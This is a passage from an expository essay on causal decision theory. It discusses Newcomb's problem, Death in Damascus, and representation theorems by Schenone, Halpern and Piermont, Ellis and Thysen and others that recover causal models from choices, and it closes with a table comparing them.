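Schenone's framework does not guarantee that separation. The policy comes before the prediction in the model, although the choice comes after the prediction in the story. Beliefs about a predictor who might foresee the policy also violate the completeness condition. Once Jo has fixed D, observing a choice gives Jo no further information about the prediction, but forcing a choice does.

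We can repair this by adding Jo's plan as a variable that influences both the choice and the prediction. Forcing the choice while the plan is fixed then no longer affects M. But the problem recurs, because Jo now has to decide whether to force the plan or only the act, and a good enough predictor might foresee that too. At some point the analyst has to assume that the predictor cannot foresee the final intervention. A two-boxer can defend this assumption by saying that Jo's decision in front of the boxes comes too late to influence anything the predictor saw. The axioms don't supply this argument about timing, so it has to come from the story.

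### Probabilities for one's own choice

In the model, C has a probability of 0.5 when nobody intervenes. An onlooker betting on what Jo will do can assign this probability, but many decision theorists deny that Jo can do so while still deciding. Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn argues that people form an intention from their beliefs and desires, and only then come to believe that they will act on it. Since that belief comes from the intention, it cannot help to form the intention, and a model of the decision should leave it out.

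Joyce disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks deliberating agents don't have to base these probabilities on their past behaviour, because a decision is new evidence about what they will do. But he accepts that bets may fail to measure these probabilities. For example, if an observer offers Jo $2,000 for taking one box, Jo can profit by taking one box, since the payment exceeds the $1,000 left behind. Jo's choice then doesn't show what Jo expected to do without the offer.

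Joyce can treat this as a measurement problem. For Schenone it is more than that, because the framework defines beliefs as the probabilities that the decision maker's bets reveal. The difficulty remains if the decision maker is Jo, but not if it is a statistical model of Jo whose probabilities an analyst has written down.

One option is to drop the probabilities for C and keep only the beliefs that follow each forced choice, as Spohn does in his basic models. We could still test whether C causes M by comparing beliefs after forcing one box with beliefs after forcing two. But without probabilities for C, we can no longer say that anything causes C, so we lose the arrow from D to C that explained why the predictor is so often right.

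Spohn's solution is to add the decision as a separate variable. People can then have probabilities for their future acts, based on the decisions they expect to make. But when they decide, they know what situation they are in, so Spohn gives their actual beliefs and desires a probability of 1. Schenone's ban on impossible states rules this out, so Spohn's solution would not work in the framework without changes.

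In Newcomb's problem little depends on who is right, because forcing two boxes is better by $1,000 whatever probability Jo gives to either choice.

### Death in Damascus

Jo's probabilities matter a great deal in *Death in Damascus*, a case that Gibbard and Harper (1978) took from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death promises to come for him the next day. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ahead from very reliable predictions, and the man will die only if the book names the city he is in. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo.

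We can use the same graph, with D as the man's disposition to go to one city or the other, C as where he goes and M as the city in the book. If C and M each match D with probability 0.99, he must give "I will go to Aleppo" and "the book says Aleppo" the same probability. Call it a. If he forces himself to go to Aleppo, he survives if the book says Damascus, and vice versa, so his chances are

1 − a in Aleppo and a in Damascus.

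Suppose he starts out fairly sure that he will stay, with a = 0.2. His chance of survival is then 0.8 if he goes to Aleppo and 0.2 if he stays, so he leans towards Aleppo. As he does, he becomes more confident that he will go there and that Death has foreseen it. By the time a reaches 0.7, his chance of survival is 0.3 in Aleppo and 0.7 in Damascus, so he should stay. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* notes that the simplest version of causal decision theory does not update background beliefs while calculating, and so seems to require a prior probability for each choice. In this case the recommended choice depends on that prior, which changes as he deliberates.

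Someone who agrees with Levi and Spohn could refuse to assign the man any such probability. But the man still needs a probability for what the book says, and his only evidence about that is what he is likely to do.

Schenone's framework describes the man at a single moment, with one ranking of policies and bets for each value of a. No axiom covers how the ranking should change as he thinks about it. Philosophers have proposed several additions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, an option is self-ratifying if it is still best on the supposition that the agent takes it. Taking both boxes passes this test, but going to either city does not. Skyrms and Eells instead let the agent keep revising the probabilities until they settle. In this model they can settle only at a = 0.5, where both cities look equally good.

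That still doesn't tell him where to go. Once he has chosen either city, his chance of survival given that choice is only about 2%, so he will wish he had chosen the other. Frank Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the choice, but Joyce disagrees. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation should end in an option, not a set of probabilities. If the man can choose by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict, his chance of survival can stay at one half even after he sees the result.

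Schenone's policies seem to offer something better. If the man could force his disposition to be for Damascus and then force himself to go to Aleppo, he would survive with probability 0.99. The man in the story tries something close to this when he flees the city where he expects Death to look for him, but the appointment was always in Aleppo, and Death finds him there.

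## Other theorems that derive a causal model from choices

Schenone's decision maker reveals causal beliefs by betting after an intervention. In Halpern and Piermont's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* (2024), the decision maker ranks the interventions themselves by how the variables turn out, without any bets. The paper is the published version of their *Subjective Causality*.

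### Interventions as the only choices

Halpern and Piermont divide the variables into two groups. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and nobody can change them. Endogenous variables get theirs from structural equations. These equations have no separate noise terms, so the exogenous values determine everything else unless somebody intervenes.

An action sets some endogenous variables to chosen values. It can also be conditional, such as "if growth is high, set a high interest rate, and otherwise set a low one". The condition can involve any variable, including exogenous ones.

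In their main example, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) sets an interest rate R, which affects inflation I and employment J. Economic growth G is exogenous. Each variable is 1 if high and 0 if low, and the equations are

I = 1 − R,
J = 1 − R(1 − G).

A high rate always keeps inflation low, but it reduces employment only if growth is low. If the Fed does nothing, the rate stays at its previous level. The Fed's utility is 2J − I, so the two rates are worth:

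| | High growth | Low growth |
|---|---|---|
| Set a high rate | 2 | 0 |
| Set a low rate | 1 | 1 |

If the Fed assigns probability g to high growth, a high rate is worth 2g and a low rate is worth 1, so the Fed prefers the high rate when g is above one half. The conditional action described two paragraphs ago is worth 2g + (1 − g) = 1 + g, which is more than either fixed rate whenever the Fed is unsure about growth.

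This calculation uses the equations to rank actions. Halpern and Piermont ask when an observer can infer the equations from the ranking.

### How indifference reveals an effect

Suppose that, in a given situation, a central bank finds raising the interest rate exactly as good as raising it and also setting unemployment to 8%. Halpern and Piermont infer that raising the rate alone would bring unemployment to 8%.

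For example, suppose growth and the current rate are both low. The Fed's utility from setting a high rate is 0. It stays at 0 if the Fed also forces employment to be low, but rises to 2 if the Fed forces employment to be high. The Fed must therefore expect a high rate to reduce employment. If growth is high, the Fed is instead indifferent to forcing employment to be high, because it expects employment to stay high anyway. An observer can recover the employment equation one situation at a time by comparing conditional actions that do nothing in every other situation.

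The method assumes that interventions have no drawbacks of their own. If forcing employment to be low had one, the Fed would prefer the smaller intervention, and the observer would wrongly conclude that a high rate doesn't reduce employment. Utility in this framework depends only on the values of the variables, so it can't represent such drawbacks, including a politician's dislike of coercion.

### The five axioms

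The *cancellation* axiom, from earlier work by Blume, Easley and Halpern, largely replaces Savage's axioms. Suppose two equally long lists of actions prescribe the same interventions in every situation, each the same number of times. If every action in the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the last action in the second list must be at least as good as the last in the first.

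For example, suppose the first list contains "high rate if growth is high, otherwise low" and "low rate if growth is high, otherwise high", and the second contains "always high" and "always low". Whether or not growth is high, each list has one action that sets a high rate and one that sets a low rate. If the Fed finds the first conditional action at least as good as "always high", it must find "always low" at least as good as the second conditional action. For the Fed, the first comparison is 1 + g against 2g, and the second is 1 against g. The axiom also implies that preferences are transitive and satisfy a version of the sure-thing principle.

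*Model uniqueness* requires that, for any values of the exogenous variables, the decision maker regards at most one combination of values of the endogenous variables as possible before anyone intervenes. All uncertainty is therefore about the exogenous variables. Alex would have to list Kane's luck among them, and Kim would have to list whatever determines which patients a drug helps. So a drug that helps half of all patients and harms the other half counts as a cause of recovery here, but not in Schenone's framework if the only variables listed are treatment and recovery.

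*Definiteness* requires every variable that an intervention leaves alone to take at least one value afterwards, as judged by the indifference test. *Centeredness* requires that forcing variables to the values they already have changes nothing else. Centeredness excludes Alex's belief that merely being in an experiment lowers Kane's earnings, as does Schenone's invariance axiom.

The last axiom, *recursivity*, forbids any chain of effects that returns to the variable where it started. One variable affects another if forcing the first, perhaps along with other variables, changes which values of the second pass the indifference test. Unlike Schenone's acyclicity axiom, recursivity covers total effects as well as direct ones.

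### What the two theorems establish

According to Halpern and Piermont's first theorem, a ranking satisfies the five axioms if and only if it has a causal expected utility representation. This consists of a loop-free system of structural equations, a probability p for each combination c of exogenous values, and a utility u for each complete description of the variables. Action A is at least as good as action B exactly when

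Σ p(c) u(result of A in c) ≥ Σ p(c) u(result of B in c).

Their second theorem gives a condition for the equations to be unique, at least for exogenous values that the decision maker considers possible. Exactly one value of each variable must pass the indifference test after every intervention, which is a stronger form of definiteness.

Uniqueness can fail because indifference has two possible explanations. A central bank that cares only about inflation will be indifferent to any added intervention on employment. This could mean that employment would have taken that value anyway, or just that the bank doesn't care. Halpern and Piermont illustrate the problem with the equations X = U and X = 2U, for a person who finds X = 1 and X = 2 equally good. If this person is certain that U = 1, the two equations predict different values of X but lead to the same choices. (Their text has the person certain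 that U = 0, but then both equations predict X = 0 and there is nothing to hide.)

The same ambiguity undermines one half of the first theorem, the claim that every ranking with such a representation satisfies the axioms. The Fed in the example maximises expected utility with loop-free equations, yet it violates recursivity. When somebody fixes only employment, the Fed cares about the rate because it affects inflation, so only the current rate passes the indifference test. When somebody fixes inflation as well, the Fed no longer cares, and both rates pass. Inflation therefore counts as affecting the rate, and since the rate also affects inflation, there is a loop.

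Halpern and Piermont prove the first theorem only in the direction from the axioms to the equations, so their proof doesn't reveal this problem. An observer needs that direction to recover a model. But the axioms can't test whether a person reasons causally, because someone who does may fail them.

The Fed is also a counterexample to half of the second theorem, because it shows that strong definiteness is not necessary for uniqueness, though it is sufficient. The Fed violates strong definiteness, since any rate passes the test once inflation and employment are fixed. Its equations are still unique if it considers low growth possible. Its choices show that the rate affects both inflation and employment, and since there are no loops, neither can affect the rate. If the Fed also cared slightly about the rate itself, for example by assigning an extra utility of 0.1 to a high rate, every combination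 of the three endogenous variables would have a different utility, and the Fed would then satisfy strong definiteness and recursivity.

Schenone's framework avoids the ambiguity because an observer can attach a prize to any variable that an intervention does not fix. For example, even a central bank with no interest in employment would prefer to win a bet on it.

An observer can also infer probabilities from bets, but generally not from Halpern and Piermont's choices, because their utility function can depend on the exogenous variables. Suppose the Fed gives high growth a probability of 0.6. It would rank every action the same way if the probability were 0.5 and all utilities were 1.2 times as large under high growth and 0.8 times as large under low growth. For instance, a high rate is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the first case and 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 in the second. To infer the probability, an observer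 must assume, as the example does, that the Fed doesn't care about growth for its own sake.

Schenone's Theorem 2 therefore determines the probabilities that follow each intervention but not the underlying equations, while the choices Halpern and Piermont consider can determine the equations but not the probabilities.

### A switch for uncertainty about the model

Halpern and Piermont's decision maker has no doubts about the equations. Halpern and Piermont say that this involves no loss of generality if we are free to add exogenous variables. If the Fed is unsure whether the interest rate affects inflation, for example, we can add a variable S that works as a switch:

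I = 1 − R × S.

The rate affects inflation if S = 1 and has no effect if S = 0, so the Fed's doubt about the equation becomes ordinary uncertainty about S.

The switch works for doubts about whether an effect exists or how large it is, but not about its direction. Sam, who can't decide between Alex's and Robin's views, would need a switch that makes education affect earnings in one position and earnings affect education in the other. Recursivity combines the effects from all situations before checking for loops, so Sam would violate it, just as Sam violates Schenone's acyclicity axiom. A weaker axiom could forbid loops only within each situation, but the existing proof would have to change because it relies on a single ordering of the variables for all situations.

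Halpern and Piermont acknowledge that the switch is unsuitable when the list of variables is fixed beforehand. They conjecture that dropping model uniqueness would give a more general theorem that directly allows uncertainty about the equations.

### The forerunner with closest possible worlds

Halpern and Piermont built on a theorem in *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021), which uses possible worlds instead of equations. An action is an instruction to make some statement true, such as "the minimum wage is $15". The instruction doesn't specify what else will change. For example, some businesses might close or replace workers with machines. The decision maker works out these other changes by imagining the closest world in which the statement is true. Two policy makers with the same values and the same beliefs about the present can still disagree about the policy, because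 they may imagine different closest worlds.

An observer can recover this closeness from choices. If, in a given situation, the decision maker finds "make X or Y true" exactly as good as "make X true", then X counts as at least as close as Y. There are three axioms besides cancellation. The first is that making something true when it already is must be as good as doing nothing. The second is that, in any fully described situation, a vague instruction must be exactly as good as at least one of its more precise versions. The third is that closeness must be transitive.

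Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that anyone who satisfies these axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility over closest worlds. As in the later theorem, the probabilities are largely arbitrary. The proof starts with any distribution that gives every situation a positive probability, then adjusts the utilities to fit.

This framework allows a wider range of actions than structural equations do, such as making "X or Y" true without deciding which. It also lets decision makers respond differently to equivalent descriptions. For example, someone might support a rule that every citizen must receive at least $15 an hour but oppose a rule that every employer must pay it.

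Halpern and Piermont prove their theorem by constructing a closest-world model and converting it into structural equations. They expect the two kinds of model to differ once people plan several interventions in a row. In a system of equations, forcing the interest rate and then employment has the same result as forcing them in the opposite order. The order can matter in a closest-world model, because the first intervention moves the decision maker to a new world, and different worlds may be closest to that one.

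### Beliefs spread over many graphs

*Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) allows for uncertainty like Sam's. The decision maker chooses a value for one variable, cares about the value of another, and doesn't know which causal model connects them. The paper starts from a version of Savage's axioms and adds another, that choosing an action means intervening on a variable in the true causal model.

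According to their theorem, a decision maker's preferences are rational in Savage's sense if and only if they rank actions by essentially the formula Stern proposed for interventionist decision theory, for some utility function and some probabilities for the causal models. If Sam gives Alex's and Robin's models equal weight, the chance that Kane earns well is 0.65 after a forced degree and 0.55 after a forbidden one, as before.

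The theorem supports this way of making decisions, but it doesn't recover a causal model from choices. Sam would make the same choices if he were certain that education affects earnings and had settled on chances of 0.65 and 0.55. Choices among actions therefore reveal only the averages, not the weights behind them. The causal content comes from the added axiom, which is an assumption about what actions are rather than a condition on preferences. The proof includes the graph in the description of each uncertain event, so the decision maker has probabilities for graphs from the start.

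Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues read the formula normatively, as a rule for how people should use the causal beliefs they already have. They apply it to games in which players are unsure how their actions lead to outcomes. In the resulting "causal Nash equilibrium", each player's action is the best response to the others' actions, given that player's beliefs about the causal model.

Some evidence suggests that people's causal beliefs resemble averages over graphs. Ambuehl and Huang tested this with the intervention probabilities from their 2025 experiment. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, the subjects' beliefs were about three times closer to the best-fitting weighted average of graphs than randomly generated beliefs were. The hypothesis excludes most possible belief systems, because different graphs fitted to the same data often make similar predictions, and averaging them adds little variety.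 But random beliefs are an easy benchmark to beat, and much of the variation remained unexplained.

### Recovering a mistaken graph from choices based on data

In the theorems so far, the observer needs choices that follow interventions or are about them. Ellis and Thysen (first version 2021, latest March 2025) vary the data instead. Their decision maker sees a dataset of past actions and the values of the other variables, then chooses an action. The observer records how often the decision maker takes each action after each dataset.

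The decision maker has a fixed causal graph, which may be wrong, and cares about a single outcome variable. They predict the result of an action by applying Pearl's product formula to the frequencies in the dataset, and most often choose the action with the highest predicted expected utility. They will use the graph even if it implies independence relations that the data contradict, whereas in Schenone's framework the graph has to fit the decision maker's own probabilities.

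In the main example, a doctor treats Alzheimer's disease. The data cover 80 patients, some of whom have two kinds of abnormality in the brain, called plaques and tangles:

| | Patients | Share who are healthy |
|---|---|---|
| No plaque, no tangles | 30 | 60% |
| Plaque, no tangles | 10 | 70% |
| No plaque, tangles | 10 | 20% |
| Plaque, tangles | 30 | 30% |

Suppose a drug removes plaque from nearly every patient who takes it, and nearly everyone else has plaque. A doctor who thinks the drug also affects tangles will compare all patients without plaque, 50% of whom are healthy, with all patients who have plaque, 40% of whom are healthy, and will therefore prescribe the drug.

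A second doctor thinks that tangles came first and influenced who received the drug, so this doctor compares treated and untreated patients with the same tangle status. Half of all patients have tangles, so the predicted share of healthy patients is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% with the drug and 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% without it. The second doctor therefore withholds the drug.

Ellis and Thysen point out that two graphs which differ only in this respect fit any dataset equally well. The doctors might simply disagree about when the tangles were measured. As with Alex and Robin, the data can't show which doctor is right, but a drug company can tell from the doctors' prescriptions which graph each one uses.

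### What the choices identify, and how to test the model

Ellis and Thysen show that two features of the graph are enough to determine the predictions, so some arrows make no difference. One feature is the set of shortest causal chains from the action or a confounder to the outcome. The other is the set of confounders, which are exogenous variables that share an effect with the action. For instance, if a doctor thinks that plaque affects health directly, an additional route through a third variable doesn't change the prediction.

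An observer can find these features by changing the dataset and seeing which changes alter the choices, without knowing in advance which variable the decision maker cares about. The result requires a graph in which any two causes of the same variable are linked by an arrow. This excludes the two coins and the bell but allows Alex's original graph, in which ability affects education.

Their test also covers a harder case, where the data come from the decision maker's own past choices. Suppose a firm believes that productivity depends only on education, but the two are correlated only among majority workers, not minority workers. As the firm hires more majority workers, education appears more valuable in its records, which may lead it to hire still more of them. Ellis and Thysen argue that such feedback can explain several known biases, including the illusion of control and a preference for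 the status quo.

For the test, they assume that choices contain random errors of a standard form called logit. In a logit model, the relative frequency of two options depends only on how good each of them is, not on what else is available. A person with a mistaken graph can violate this pattern, because changing the available options changes their choices, which changes their data and therefore their predictions. The axioms allow violations only when the predictions change, so a person who makes the same predictions about two actions in two menus must choose those actions with the same relative frequency in both.

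The approach has a clear practical advantage over Schenone's, since nobody has to force Kane's ability or settle a bet about it. It works even if an employee controls only their own effort and cares only about their pay. But the observer must see many choices made after different datasets. Ambuehl and colleagues object that the method also assumes people make no mistakes when they fit their graph to the data. Someone who has the right graph but calculates badly could look like someone with the wrong graph.

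### Mistaken models and short descriptions

Ellis and Thysen's decision maker comes from a 2016 model by the economist Ran Spiegler, in which people interpret data through a wrong causal graph. The graph may, for example, reverse cause and effect or leave out a relevant variable. Spiegler starts with a graph and derives behaviour from it. Ellis and Thysen note that this work had no axiomatic foundation, and their theorems make it possible to check whether someone's behaviour fits such an account.

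In a 2020 model by Eliaz and Spiegler, people choose between causal stories and prefer the one that predicts the better outcome when fitted to the data. Ambuehl and colleagues illustrate this with mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic. If most people wear masks, infections are low, and the false story that masks do nothing becomes attractive because people who believe it expect low infections without the inconvenience of a mask. If few people wear masks, infections are high, and the true story becomes attractive because it offers a way to reduce them, so neither story can fully replace the other.

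The evidence for this model is mixed. One study found that it could explain changes in Americans' beliefs about preventive behaviour during the pandemic. But when Ambuehl and Thysen tested its central assumption in an experiment, most subjects did the opposite and chose according to the worst outcome that a story allowed. A person's causal model may therefore depend partly on what they hope or fear is true, whereas Schenone, like Halpern and Piermont, treats it as given.

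According to Ambuehl and colleagues' summary, the economists Yotam Alexander and Itzhak Gilboa (2023) propose that people regard x as a cause of y to the extent that taking x into account reduces the Kolmogorov complexity of y, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces y. For example, a minute-by-minute record of whether a lamp is on may be long and irregular, so producing it may take a long program. A program that is given the same record for the lamp's switch only has to copy it.

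This explains why people find some causes more illuminating than others, but a shorter description doesn't by itself show which variable is the cause, because a record of the lamp simplifies the record of the switch as much as the reverse. Ellis and Thysen add that Alexander and Gilboa do not explicitly connect their notion to choice, so an observer can't use it to recover beliefs from behaviour.

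### The theorems compared

Which theorem is useful depends largely on what an observer can vary. The observer controls the interventions and the stakes in Schenone's theorem, offers interventions with conditions attached in Halpern and Piermont's, and controls the data in Ellis and Thysen's.

| | What the decision maker chooses | What an observer recovers | Can the decision maker be unsure of the graph? | Are payoffs separate from the variables? |
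|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schenone | An intervention, then a bet | Probabilities after each intervention, and a causal graph | No | Yes |
| Halpern and Piermont | Interventions, including conditional ones | Structural equations, if indifference does not hide them | Only through a switch variable, and not about an arrow's direction | No |
| Bjorndahl and Halpern | Instructions to make a statement true | An ordering of worlds by closeness | No graph is involved | No |
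| Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues | A value for one variable | Average outcome probabilities, but not the weights on graphs | Yes | No |
| Ellis and Thysen | An action, after seeing data | Shortest causal chains, confounders and the outcome that matters | No, but the graph can be wrong | No |
| Spiegler | An action, after seeing data | Nothing, since the theory assumes the graph | No, but the graph can be wrong | No |
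| Alexander and Gilboa | Nothing | Nothing, since causes depend on length of description | Not applicable | Not applicable |
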